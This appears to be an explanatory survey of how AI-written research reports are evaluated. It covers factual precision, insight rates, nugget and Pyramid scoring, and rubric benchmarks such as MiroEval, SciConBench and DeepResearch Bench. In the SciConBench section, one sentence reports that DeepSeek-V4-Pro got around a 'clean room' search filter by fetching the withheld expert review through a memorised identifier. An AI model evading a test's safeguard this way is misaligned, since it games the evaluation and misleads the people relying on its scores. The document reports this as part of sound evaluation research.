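Yang and colleagues measure accuracy with a narrow form of factual precision that covers only numerical values, excluding dates. The model compares each number with the source and marks it as correct, incorrect or "don't know". The score is the number of correct values divided by the total marked correct or incorrect.

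The team used these measures to test AnalysisBank, its method for writing reports using a library of reasoning patterns taken from expert reports. One pattern is to compare a company's fall in revenue with those of its competitors. The system finds patterns that fit the new data, applies each one separately, and combines the results into a report. The table compares this with just asking the same model for a report ("direct"). The reports were based on either transcripts of companies' earnings calls or tables of market prices.

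| Model and source | Correct numbers, direct (%) | Insight rate, direct (%) | Correct numbers, AnalysisBank (%) | Insight rate, AnalysisBank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, earnings | 94.9 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, earnings | 98.5 | 3.7 | 97.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, earnings | 98.9 | 5.7 | 97.7 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.1, earnings | 99.3 | 15.7 | 98.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, market prices | 88.7 | 3.8 | 92.1 | 22.5 |
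| Qwen3.5-9B, market prices | 93.6 | 5.2 | 89.8 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, market prices | 94.0 | 5.5 | 90.9 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.1, market prices | 94.8 | 9.8 | 95.5 | 22.3 |

With Qwen3.5-9B on earnings calls, the direct reports had higher precision than the others, 98.5% against 97.2%, but less than a sixth of the insight rate. They also had fewer hops per claim, 1.82 against 2.61. Even among direct reports, precision near the top of the scale is a poor guide to the insight rate. Three of the four models got between 98.5% and 99.3% of their numbers right on earnings calls, while their insight rates ranged from 3.7% to 15.7%.

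### What people made of the insights

Since a model assigned the labels, the team had two people relabel 277 claims without seeing the model's labels or which method had produced each claim. These two people labeled 15.3% of AnalysisBank's claims novel, compared with 1.7% for the best competing method, so the difference doesn't depend on the model's labels alone.

But the two people often disagreed about individual claims. Their agreement on whether a claim was novel was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rates for whole reports were steadier, with a correlation of 0.64 between human and model insight rates. So the insight rate can be used to compare sets of reports, but the label on a single claim is weak evidence about that claim.

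Two annotators from the team's professional network also ranked whole reports by insight. On earnings calls, they ranked AnalysisBank's report above the direct one in 29 of 30 judgments. Their preference was weaker on market prices, where in 19 of 30 judgments they ranked AnalysisBank's report above one from a method that uses templates for whole reports.

Yang and colleagues illustrate a novel claim with an example that shows what their two scores can miss. A report on Paramount says that operating cash flow grew 34% to $347 million, but that this is only 31.5% of a competitor's $1.1 billion, "suggesting lower cash flow efficiency". The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because a smaller company would normally have a smaller cash flow. The pattern the system was following called for relating each company's cash flow to its market value, but the claim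 gives no market values. The precision score covers the figures and not the conclusion, and the insight rate counts the claim as a success.

### Thirteen deep research systems

Each of AnalysisBank's reports is based on a single transcript or table, while deep research systems choose their own sources. *MiroEval*, by the MiroMind team, compares 13 of these systems using reports collected in March 2026. The table shows the results for the 70 questions without attached files.

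| System | Synthesis | Insight | Factuality | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.4 | 72.7 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 74.0 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 74.3 | 83.3 | 73.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.2 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
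| Doubao | 64.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 53.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 67.1 |
| ChatGLM | 63.2 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 | 61.1 |
| Grok | 58.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 55.4 | 54.8 | 72.6 | 64.2 |

The "synthesis" score covers more than how well a report combines sources. It is a weighted average of ratings by a model judge, GPT-5.1, for coverage, insight, clarity, instruction-following, and up to three qualities chosen for the question. The weights also depend on the question. The insight column is a closer measure of analytical depth. Factuality is the share of a report's checked statements that the verifier labels "right", averaged across reports.

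Kimi and Manus show the contrast most clearly. Kimi has the second-highest synthesis score but one of the lowest factuality scores, while Manus has the lowest synthesis score and an above-average factuality score. The MiroMind team concludes that Kimi's reports sometimes include interpretations without enough support, and that Manus's cautious approach limits the depth of its analysis.

That explanation is plausible, but the counts are also consistent with others. Kimi's reports were six times as long as Manus's and contained about 79 checkable statements each, compared with about 37. More than half of the difference in accuracy comes from statements the verifier could not settle rather than ones it found wrong. The verifier also mainly checks statements about things like quantities, dates and events, so Kimi's low score may have little to do with its interpretations.

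*MiroEval* describes the relation between synthesis and factuality across systems as weakly positive, without giving a correlation. The correlation calculated from its published scores is 0.51, or 0.47 with the insight column in place of synthesis. The more accurate systems tended to write better reports, but with many exceptions. A straight line fitted to the 13 systems predicts a synthesis score of about 63 for Kimi and 68 for Manus, but Kimi scored 12 points higher than predicted and Manus 12 points lower.

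With so few systems, the correlation also depends heavily on which ones are included:

| Systems included | Correlation of synthesis and factuality |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.51 |
| Without Kimi | 0.71 |
| Without the three MiroThinker systems | 0.23 |
| Without MiroThinker and OpenAI | −0.25 |

Leaving out the MiroThinker systems is a reasonable check because all three come from one developer, so they are hardly independent evidence. That developer, MiroMind, also made the benchmark, and its MiroThinker-H1 ranks first overall. Half of the 70 questions are based on the kinds of queries people put to MiroMind's system during internal testing. On those, MiroThinker-H1 leads OpenAI by 76.0 to 74.2. On the other half, which a program generated from current web trends, OpenAI leads by 79.3 to 79.0. Both gaps are small, but first place seems to depend on the choice of questions.

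The strongest evidence for a positive relation comes from 30 more questions with attached files such as images and spreadsheets. Across the ten systems that could handle them, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.83, or 0.73 without MiroThinker. Kimi was not among the ten, which probably explains part of the difference.

### How the research was done

The process column rates how a system worked, based on the record of its searches and notes. The judge assesses how widely the system searched, how deeply it followed up on what it found, whether it refined its conclusions, how critically it treated its sources, and how much effort it wasted. The judge also compares the record with the finished report.

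The MiroMind team reports a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the average of synthesis and factuality. When each is calculated separately from the published scores, the process score's correlation is 0.85 with factuality but only 0.66 with synthesis. Careful research therefore seems to be a better sign of accurate statements than of a good report, at least as these judges score them.

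Kimi's scores again show why. Its research scored 59.4 for analytical depth, which was only average, and 46.8 for conclusions the judge could trace to the research record, compared with 59.0 for OpenAI. Its insights may still be sound, but readers have less to check them against.

### Do other comparisons agree?

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with some of the same researchers, found no positive relation. It tested nine systems from 2025, none of them MiroThinker, on 100 questions. The published scores give a correlation of −0.24 between report quality and the share of statements the verifier labelled right, or −0.14 if quality is measured by the insight score alone. Manus was the most accurate, at 82.3%, but had the second-lowest quality. Gemini did well at both, with the highest quality and the second-highest accuracy.

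Evidence from financial research is similarly mixed. For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four deep research systems write investor reports on large American companies. A model judge scored analytical depth from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), based on whether the report explained causes, dealt with uncertainty and drew conclusions an investor could use. The researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims.

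| Writer | Analytical depth (1 to 4) | Claims that the cited pages supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 3.73 | not compared |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 69.6 |
| OpenAI | 2.60 | 86.0 |
| Grok | 2.60 | 53.2 |
| Perplexity | 2.40 | 75.6 |

OpenAI's and Grok's reports are equally deep, although their shares of supported claims differ by almost 33 points. Gemini's reports are the deepest of the AI reports but have a smaller share of supported claims than OpenAI's or Perplexity's. This is partly because the links for 13.1% of Gemini's claims were too general, changeable or inaccessible to check, compared with 2.9% for OpenAI. Leaving those claims out raises Gemini's supported share to 80%, level with Perplexity's, while OpenAI's rises only to 89%.

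Four systems are too few for a meaningful correlation. Together, the three benchmarks suggest that accuracy and analysis are partly separate abilities. Better systems may be better at both, but an accuracy score can't replace a measure of analysis.

### Reports that look complete

A report can also cover every expected topic without containing the facts its readers need. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 written by AI. The reports covered two hurricanes, a cyclone, an earthquake and a flood. Relief workers use such reports during a disaster to find out who needs help, what others are doing and what is missing.

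Kumar listed 15 kinds of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, funding and access to the affected area. A model judge gave each report 1 point for every kind present and half a point for every kind partly present. The average of these scores is the report's completeness. This measures coverage of topics, not analysis, but it is similar to what a reader notices when skimming a well-organised report.

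The AI systems, two DeepSeek models, wrote from up to 400 social media posts from a single day. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821. The difference is far too small to be significant, and the other three judges scored the professionals higher. The judges also saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report. When Kumar had 12 long professional reports judged in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, much more than the AI's apparent lead of 0.006. Still, the AI reports looked about as complete as the professional ones.

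But for the three disasters with the largest number of professional reports, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. In every comparison, they were also less likely to state the report's issuer, date and series.

The AI systems mostly did not invent their figures. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the AI reports also appeared in that day's posts, and a manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches. But only about 15% of the AI reports' figures appeared in the same-day official report, so their measured precision depends heavily on which source is used as evidence. A figure that the official report leaves out may still be true, but the low overlap shows that the AI and official reports used very different figures to describe the disaster.

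A better writer could not have closed this gap with the same material. The manual check confirmed that 45 of 50 official figures marked as missing from the posts really were missing. A system that draws sound conclusions from such posts would still be relying on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence, and neither its precision against the posts nor its completeness would reveal this.

### From systems to single reports

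Someone choosing a system can make some use of a correlation across systems. Someone holding one report can't, because the relation between single reports may be quite different, as in this invented example:

| Report | Factual precision (%) | Insight rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System A, easy question | 98 | 20 |
| System A, hard question | 92 | 30 |
| System B, easy question | 88 | 5 |
| System B, hard question | 82 | 15 |

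System A has higher average precision and a higher average insight rate. But within each system, the report with the higher precision has the lower insight rate. This could easily happen in practice, since a hard question requires more inference and its facts may be harder to find.

The averages that *MiroEval* and Yang and colleagues publish can't show whether reports with more accurate facts also contain better analysis. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating IT support tickets, compares ratings for individual cases. Across 987 cases, accuracy and technical depth had a correlation of only 0.15, so differences in one account for about 2% of the variation in the other. Longer reports were not more accurate. The longest fifth had an average accuracy rating of 2.59, against 2.75 for the shortest fifth.

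Support tickets are very different from research questions, and this accuracy score is a rating of a report, not the share of its claims that are supported. Even so, the result is a reason not to read much into a single report's score. If a deep research report has a factual precision of 97%, readers can infer something about its facts but, on present evidence, very little about its reasoning.

### Does analysis cost accuracy?

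An inference can go wrong in more ways than a single fact. Suppose a conclusion needs three facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a reasoning step with a 95% chance of being valid. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.98³ × 0.95, or about 89%. A writer who adds such conclusions to a list of facts should expect a slightly higher error rate, even if they are just as careful.

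Compared with direct reports, AnalysisBank had an insight rate 14 points higher on average, with only a small increase in wrong numbers. Precision fell in six of the eight pairs and rose in two, for an average drop of 1.4 points. But for Qwen3.5-9B on earnings calls, the share of wrong numbers almost doubled, from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the input the model received for writing the final report, again with Qwen3.5-9B on earnings calls. The "findings" are the results of applying the expert patterns, and the "signals" are facts extracted from the transcript.

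| Material for the final report | Insight rate (%) | Correct numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 25.1 | 94.1 |
| Findings and signals | 23.8 | 97.2 |
| Signals only | 11.1 | 98.8 |

There is a slight trade-off between accuracy and insight. Giving the model the extracted facts along with the findings cut wrong numbers from 5.9% to 2.8% and lowered insight by only 1.3 points. Some of the inaccuracy that seems to come from analysis may therefore arise because the model isn't working closely enough from the sources.

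Because claims can be wrong in ways other than their numbers, a person also checked 564 claims of all kinds against the source. With the small Qwen3-8B, the source contradicted 15.3% of AnalysisBank's claims and 5.5% of those from competing methods. With the stronger DeepSeek model, the figures were 4.7% and 6.6%, too close to show a real difference. The source contradicted novel claims more often than average with both models, in 8 of 28 cases for Qwen and 3 of 32 for DeepSeek. These samples are small, but they suggest that pushing a weak model to analyse produces many false conclusions, and that the problem shrinks as models improve. All the models in the study are weaker than today's best.

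In the same check, the source could neither confirm nor contradict 61% to 69% of AnalysisBank's novel claims. A metric that counts every unconfirmed claim as unsupported would penalize all of these. If the proportion is about 65% for Qwen3.5-9B too, unconfirmed insights alone would lower the precision of its AnalysisBank reports on earnings calls by 15 points, but that of its direct reports by only 2. A 1.3-point difference in correct numbers would become a difference of roughly 13 points or more in factual precision, mostly because the better-reasoned reports make more claims that go beyond the transcript.

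## Can we measure whether a text covers what matters?

If four people summarise the same documents, they will choose different facts, but a few facts will probably appear in all four summaries. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) uses this overlap to measure importance. In its *Pyramid method*, annotators compare several human summaries and group statements with the same meaning into content units. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Usually only a few units have the top weight and many have a weight of 1, which gives the pyramid its shape.

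Suppose four transport experts each summarise the evidence on the electric buses:

| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| The range falls to 150 kilometres in January | 4 |
| Each bus costs €500,000 | 3 |
| The depot needs a new power supply | 3 |
| The buses cost less to run | 2 |
| The buses make less noise | 1 |
| Spare parts take eight weeks to arrive | 1 |

To score a new summary, the evaluator adds up the weights of its units and divides by the highest total possible with that number of units. A summary that gives the January range, the price and the running costs has a total of 9. The highest possible total for three units is 10, so the summary scores 0.90. Another summary gives the running costs, the noise and the spare parts. It totals 4 and scores 0.40. FActScore would give both 100%, because it counts every supported fact equally.

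The Pyramid method also penalises filler. If the first summary adds the colour of the seats, which no expert mentioned, its total stays at 9, but the best possible total for four units is 12, so its score falls to 0.75. Its FActScore stays at 100%.

These weights take a lot of work to produce, since every question needs several human summaries and careful annotation. They also measure agreement among writers, which is not quite the same as importance to the reader. If only one expert realises that an eight-week wait for parts could leave half the fleet in the depot, that fact still gets the lowest weight. But equal weights are hard to defend too. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) is one of several recent attempts to build importance into factuality scores.

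### From content units to nuggets

Another approach takes less work because it needs only one list of points that a good answer should contain. Each point, called a *nugget*, is fixed before scoring. In the question-answering tests of the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, assessors wrote nuggets for each question and marked them as "vital" or "okay". They judged importance themselves instead of counting summaries. The simplest score is factual recall measured against this list.

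Today a language model often does some or all of this work. It can write the nuggets, label their importance and decide whether an answer contains them. That last step may require an answer to state the whole nugget, or it may allow partial credit.

Specialists can also write the list. For *QRC-Eval*, a test of business reports described in *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), business experts wrote 200 questions and listed the key points for each, such as a product's technical specifications or a company's market position. The test measures a report's relevance by how well its claims match these points. Its "depth" score is based on the URL path segments of the sources the system retrieved, so it measures how far into websites the search went, not the depth of the report's analysis.

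### ICAT: coverage of a question's aspects

Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025) introduced ICAT in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*. It replaces specific nuggets with the aspects, or subtopics, of a question. *Plan-and-Refine* (2025), which uses ICAT to test a search-based writing system, describes three versions:

- In the manual version, people supply the subtopics and record which documents address each one.
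- In the semi-automatic version, people supply the subtopics, but a language model decides which of them a document covers.
- In the automatic version, a language model also generates the subtopics.

ICAT checks the claims in the answer against a collection of documents, then combines factuality and coverage in an F-measure. Suppose the question about the buses has eight aspects, including price, range, charging and noise. A report has 18 supported claims out of 20 but covers only four aspects. With factuality and coverage weighted equally, the report scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If the writer swaps some repetitive claims for equally accurate ones on the four missing aspects, the score rises to 0.95. F1@K would not change, because its recall term only counts supported claims.

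Aspects are broad, though. A report that gives only the buses' summer range of 250 kilometres has addressed "range", even though the January range determines which routes they can run.

The list of aspects may also be incomplete. As Jing notes, ICAT checks aspects that the task prescribes in advance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that a question often doesn't specify all the facts that matter to an open-ended answer. For example, a model that generates subtopics from "Should the city replace its diesel buses?" might miss the depot's power supply, which the question doesn't mention.

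### DeepScholar-Bench: nuggets from one human text

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) takes its nuggets from expert-written text. Each system being tested receives the abstract of a new research paper and has to write the paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier research on the topic. The main test uses 63 papers from April to June 2025. A language model extracts nuggets from the section that the paper's own authors wrote, and the score is the share of these nuggets that appear in the system's version.

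OpenAI's deep research system scored highest among the existing systems, at 39.2%. The human sections scored 100%, but only because the nuggets came from them. Nobody asked a second expert to write a section for the same paper, so we don't know whether a good human writer would score 90% or 50%.

This gap matters more in another experiment, where Patel and colleagues gave their own system, running on Claude, the important references from the human section so it didn't have to find them. Nugget coverage rose from 30.7% to 52.8%. They conclude that AI systems struggle to bring out the important facts even with good sources. That probably explains part of the missing coverage, but two competent writers with the same 20 papers would also choose different things to say about them.

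The team had 11 doctoral students in computer science check some of the model's labels. The labels matched the students' majority judgment 83.33% of the time on whether a nugget was vital or okay, and 65.9% of the time on whether a reference was important or replaceable.

The first figure is reasonably good, but both the students and the model labeled two thirds of the nuggets vital, so random labels in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. The published percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the sample could have been as small as 12 nuggets. The figure also covers only importance. It doesn't show how often the model was right about whether a report contained a nugget, which is the step that produces the coverage score.

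The agreement on references is weak, because chance alone would give about 50%. The students considered half of the references important, and the model identified only about half of those. The benchmark therefore measures coverage of important references against an incomplete list. OpenAI's system scored 18.7% on this measure.

### Comparing AI conclusions with expert reviews

Measuring a literature survey's coverage mostly means checking whether it includes facts about earlier papers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to texts produced by synthesis. Its benchmark, SciConBench, uses Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a short conclusion. A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the experts' conclusion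 serves as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

An AI system could score well by finding the review and copying it. The team therefore built a "clean room" that filters Cochrane pages and other likely leaks out of the system's search results. The filter needs some upkeep. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around an early version by using a memorised article identifier to fetch the review from another database.

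The scoring splits both conclusions into atomic facts and compares them in both directions:

precision = share of the AI's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the experts' facts that the AI's conclusion supports

If an AI conclusion has ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts two, its precision is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. A contradiction therefore lowers precision more than a fact the review doesn't mention.

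The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The table shows average scores for some of the systems. The F1 column averages the F1 of each conclusion, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| System | Precision, clean room | Recall, clean room | F1, clean room | F1, unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.508 |
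| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.384 | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.392 |

These systems date from 2025. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached an F1 of 0.411 in the clean room, but no model exceeded 0.49 on any of the three measures. The clean room lowered every system's score, so some of the apparently good synthesis in unrestricted tests is retrieval of the answer.

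The low scores don't mean most of what these systems write is false. When doctors checked 129 facts from AI conclusions against the full reviews, the reviews supported 54, contradicted 19 and did not settle the other 56. Some of those 56 may be true and come from good studies that the reviews left out. The automatic judge reads only a review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it can also miss support in the body.

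Here too, there is no independent human score for comparison. Jung and colleagues submitted the experts' own conclusions as answers and got an F1 of 0.95, which shows that a perfect match scores close to 1. A second, independent team of reviewers would surely score lower.

Contradictions are harder to explain away. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The team also read 20 records of how systems reached their conclusions. In 18, the system made mistakes in synthesis, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain evidence. In only 6 did the system have problems finding or choosing sources.

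Checking coverage (recall) was also easier than checking correctness (precision). Two doctors agreed on 83% of the recall labels but only 69% of the precision labels, and the model judge's labels matched the doctors' about as often as the doctors' labels matched each other.

### Lost caution and lost numbers

Doctors also reviewed 469 of the extracted facts and found 96.4% faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% complete. Jung and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake the splitter made, both of which affect the parts of a medical conclusion that take the most judgment to get right.

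The first is overstated certainty. In a conclusion about melatonin for people with breast cancer, an AI wrote that "some studies" had also noted less toxicity from chemotherapy. The splitter turned this into the claim that melatonin has been associated with reduced toxicity "in some treatment settings". The original remark was about a few studies, but the extracted fact reads like a finding about when the treatment works. A verifier that rejected this fact would penalise the AI for a claim it had worded carefully.

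The second is a lost effect size. Another conclusion said that a "modestly higher" risk of lymphoma could not be excluded for children taking a group of arthritis drugs. It gave a hazard ratio of 2.64, meaning an estimated rate 2.64 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 7.51. The extracted fact included the modestly higher risk but left out the numbers. Readers of that fact would not know that the best estimate is more than double the risk, or that the data are also compatible with no increase. If the writer had wrongly given the ratio as 1.2 or 12, the splitter could have produced the same fact, and anyone checking it would not have seen the error.

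At these rates, a conclusion with 25 facts would contain about one unfaithful fact and one incomplete one.

### Insight recall in MedInsightBench

*MedInsightBench* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of insights instead of facts. It has 332 cancer cases with 3,933 insights, which language models drew from pathology reports and people then checked. A system receives an image of the tumour tissue and a goal for the analysis, and writes its own insights.

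To calculate recall, the evaluator finds the system's closest match for each insight on the list and averages the match scores. To calculate precision, the evaluator finds the closest match on the list for each of the system's insights and averages those scores. The evaluator scores matches using either word overlap or language models.

In a bus version of this test, the list has two insights. One is that the January range rules out the longest routes, and the other is that the depot's power supply limits how many buses can charge at once. A system writes three insights, with these match scores:

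| System's insight | Match with "range" | Match with "power supply" |
|---|---|---|
| Long routes will need recharging in winter | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cold weather makes long routes difficult | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Diesel buses could run the long routes in winter only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Recall is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5. Precision is the average of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, also 0.5. The second insight mostly repeats the first but still gets credit for matching the list. The third may be the most useful to the council, yet leaving it out would raise precision to 0.7. Zhu and colleagues describe precision as a test of whether insights are factually grounded, but the formula measures only their similarity to the list.

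Many of the listed insights are also plain findings. In one published case of tongue cancer, five of the ten insights are labelled descriptive, including one that the edges of the removed tissue were free of tumour. Another is that the surgeon's samples included 44 lymph nodes, one of them with cancer. The system can't get that number from an image of the tumour, so it can't achieve full recall however well it analyses the image.

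Zhu and colleagues recognise that a good insight may be missing from the list, and add a novelty score. Three language models judge each unmatched insight, and it counts if at least two accept it. The score is

(matched insights + accepted unmatched insights) / all insights

Matched insights also count toward the novelty score, so a system that only reproduced the list would get the maximum. Zhu and colleagues publish the score with and without the accepted unmatched insights, and the difference is the share that is new. Their own system, MedInsightAgent, has a higher novelty score than the Qwen model it is built on (0.50 versus 0.45), but accepted unmatched insights make up only 7% of its output, compared with 10% of Qwen's.

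People then reviewed 60 insights that had passed the novelty filter, 30 from each system. They judged 13 of MedInsightAgent's and 8 of Qwen's to be new, and the rest to be already known or trivial. The filter therefore let through more known or trivial insights than new ones.

### Can a nugget hold a conclusion?

Nuggets can be more than simple facts. One nugget in the tongue cancer case is that having one affected lymph node out of 44, with no spread beyond the node, suggests an intermediate risk of recurrence. A strict judge could require a report to state both the evidence and the conclusion. SciConBench goes further, because its reference facts come from conclusions that experts reached by weighing many studies. A system that scores well in the clean room has probably done some synthesis.

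This works best when experts expect the answer to take a particular form. A Cochrane question specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes, so two sound conclusions should have much in common. Even then, judges can disagree about whether two conclusions match. In one case, experts concluded that extra rehabilitation on top of the usual programme "may provide added benefits" after a stroke. An AI system wrote that higher doses and intensities of therapy generally lead to better movement in the later phases of recovery. One doctor counted this as a match, but the other doctor and the model judge did not.

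A match also doesn't show that the writer had good reasons. Suppose a nugget for the bus report is that the city should start with the shorter routes. A report that recommends this because short routes have friendlier passengers still matches. An evaluator could add the January range as a second nugget, but a report could match both by mentioning the range in one section and basing its recommendation on the friendly passengers in another. Combining the reason and the conclusion in one nugget solves this, but it also rejects a report that reaches the same conclusion for another good reason, such as the cost of installing chargers along the road.

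### Insights that nobody listed

Keeping diesel buses for the long routes in winter could let the city buy electric buses now without new chargers. If no expert thought of this suggestion, a nugget score gives it no credit. The Pyramid method gives it a weight of 0, the same as the colour of the seats, and including it lowers the first summary's score from 0.90 to 0.75. It also lowers insight precision, as in the example above.

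A longer list helps with points that some experts would make and others would forget. It helps much less with originality, since few people anticipate the most original points. The Pyramid method weights a point by how many experts make it, regardless of how good it is, so a point that only one expert in four makes gets a quarter of the weight of one that they all make.

Evaluators could instead read the reports first and add any sound new insights to the list. Someone would first have to decide whether each insight was sound and useful, which can't be done by matching a text against a list. The evaluators would then have to rescore the earlier reports.

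## Can a rubric measure analytical depth?

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring a text, and a model judge usually decides whether the text meets each one. The criteria can describe qualities of the reasoning as well as content, so a rubric, unlike a nugget score, can give credit for a good argument that nobody listed in advance.

Take the bus report's argument that the city should start with the shorter routes, because of the buses' winter range, and expect smaller savings than the manufacturer predicts. Suppose a rubric has three items for this passage:

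1. It concludes that the buses cannot run the 200-kilometre routes in January without recharging (5 points).
2. It gives a reason for expecting smaller savings than the manufacturer predicts (4 points).
3. It compares shorter routes with another option, such as chargers along the road (3 points).

The table shows scores for the passage and two variations on it. For the last column, we assume that all the figures are right and that splitting the text loses the links between claims.

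| Passage | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Rubric score | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument | Yes | Yes | No | 75% | 100% |
| Bare list of ranges, route lengths and fuel use | No | No | No | 0% | 100% |
| Same argument, but with the buses' price as the reason for smaller savings | Yes | Yes | No | 75% | 100% |

The rubric distinguishes the argument from the list, which factual precision can't do. But it gives the flawed argument as many points as the original. A price of €500,000 makes a bus a worse investment but doesn't change how much fuel it saves. The argument still passes item 2, which requires a reason but not a sound one.

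### Choices in designing a rubric

Item 1 fits only this report, while an item such as "explains causes" would fit almost any. General items make scores easier to compare across questions, but items written for one question let a judge look for the particular arguments a good answer needs.

Somebody also has to write the rubric items. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), benchmarks for deep research take their expected content from expert reports, Wikipedia, model-generated criteria or research graphs, and automate the work to varying degrees. Experts are expensive. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work for 2,593 items, about an hour each. A language model is much cheaper, but it may miss what a specialist would consider essential. It can also make good items worse. When the *ResearchRubrics* team had a model expand the expert-written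 items with qualifiers and examples, model judges agreed with people much less often.

Yes-or-no items are simple to apply, but they give a careful comparison and a passing mention the same score. A ten-point scale can separate the two if judges agree on what a 6 means. Haque and colleagues chose a four-level scale for their financial reports because they expected people and models to use it more consistently than a ten-level one.

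Weights can be fixed or can vary by question, as in *MiroEval*. Varying them makes sense because a recommendation needs more analysis than a timeline, but an overall score of 60 can then mean different things for different questions.

Finally, a judge can score a report by itself or next to a reference report on the same question.

### DeepResearch Bench: scoring against another report

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a reference report. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. They analysed about 96,000 queries to a search-assisted chatbot to match the mix of topics to real demand, and specialists then wrote the tasks.

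The benchmark scores quality and citations separately. For quality, a model judge does the following:

1. It sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, based on the task. It repeats this several times and averages the results.
2. It writes detailed criteria under each of the four headings and gives them weights too.
3. It reads the report alongside the reference report and gives both of them points on every criterion.

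If the report's weighted total is *T* and the reference's is *R*, then

score = 100 × *T*/(*T* + *R*)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50. *O-Researcher* (2026) summarises the insight criterion as covering analysis, novelty and depth beyond "simple information aggregation".

The citation test checks whether cited pages support the statements that cite them. It reports the share of citations that are supported and the average number of supported citations per task.

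In the 2025 results, Gemini's deep research system had the highest insight score, 48.5, followed by OpenAI's at 45.3. A score near 50 is expected for Gemini, because the reference reports came from its own system in April 2025. Perplexity had the most accurate citations of the four deep research systems, at 90.2% compared with Gemini's 81.4%, but scored only 39.4 for insight.

Du and colleagues chose relative scoring because judges who saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. Fan and colleagues score reports without a reference, and their results are somewhat bunched in the same way. Their judge rates *insightfulness* from 0 to 4, based on whether a report offers fresh viewpoints and well-reasoned arguments instead of just compiling information. Over 100 queries, the four systems scored between 2.96 (Perplexity) and 3.38 (Qwen). Some of the researchers on this study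 work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

Fan and colleagues also measure repetition, which can make a thin report look thorough. Their judge compares up to 30 pairs of paragraphs from each report and rates each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap. Gemini had the second-highest insightfulness score, 3.22, but the lowest score for avoiding repetition, 3.15. Perplexity's much shorter reports scored highest for avoiding repetition, at 3.71.

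Using a reference report has its own drawback, because scores have less room to rise as systems improve. If the judge gives the reference 8 out of 10 on every criterion, even a perfect report scores only 10/18, or 55.6. This maximum depends on how many points the judge gives the reference, which can't be seen from the final scores.

### ResearchRubrics: items written by people

Sharma and colleagues grade with rubrics and no reference report. Their benchmark has 101 prompts in nine areas, from business planning to history, and each prompt has 20 to 43 rubric items. One person drafted each prompt and its items, another reviewed them, and a third made final changes. These contributors, whom the paper calls experts, had strong science or engineering backgrounds and worked on familiar subjects, but they were not necessarily specialists in them.

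Each item has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something that a report must contain, and negative weights penalise errors or irrelevant material. The judge gives each item a verdict of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied), and

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

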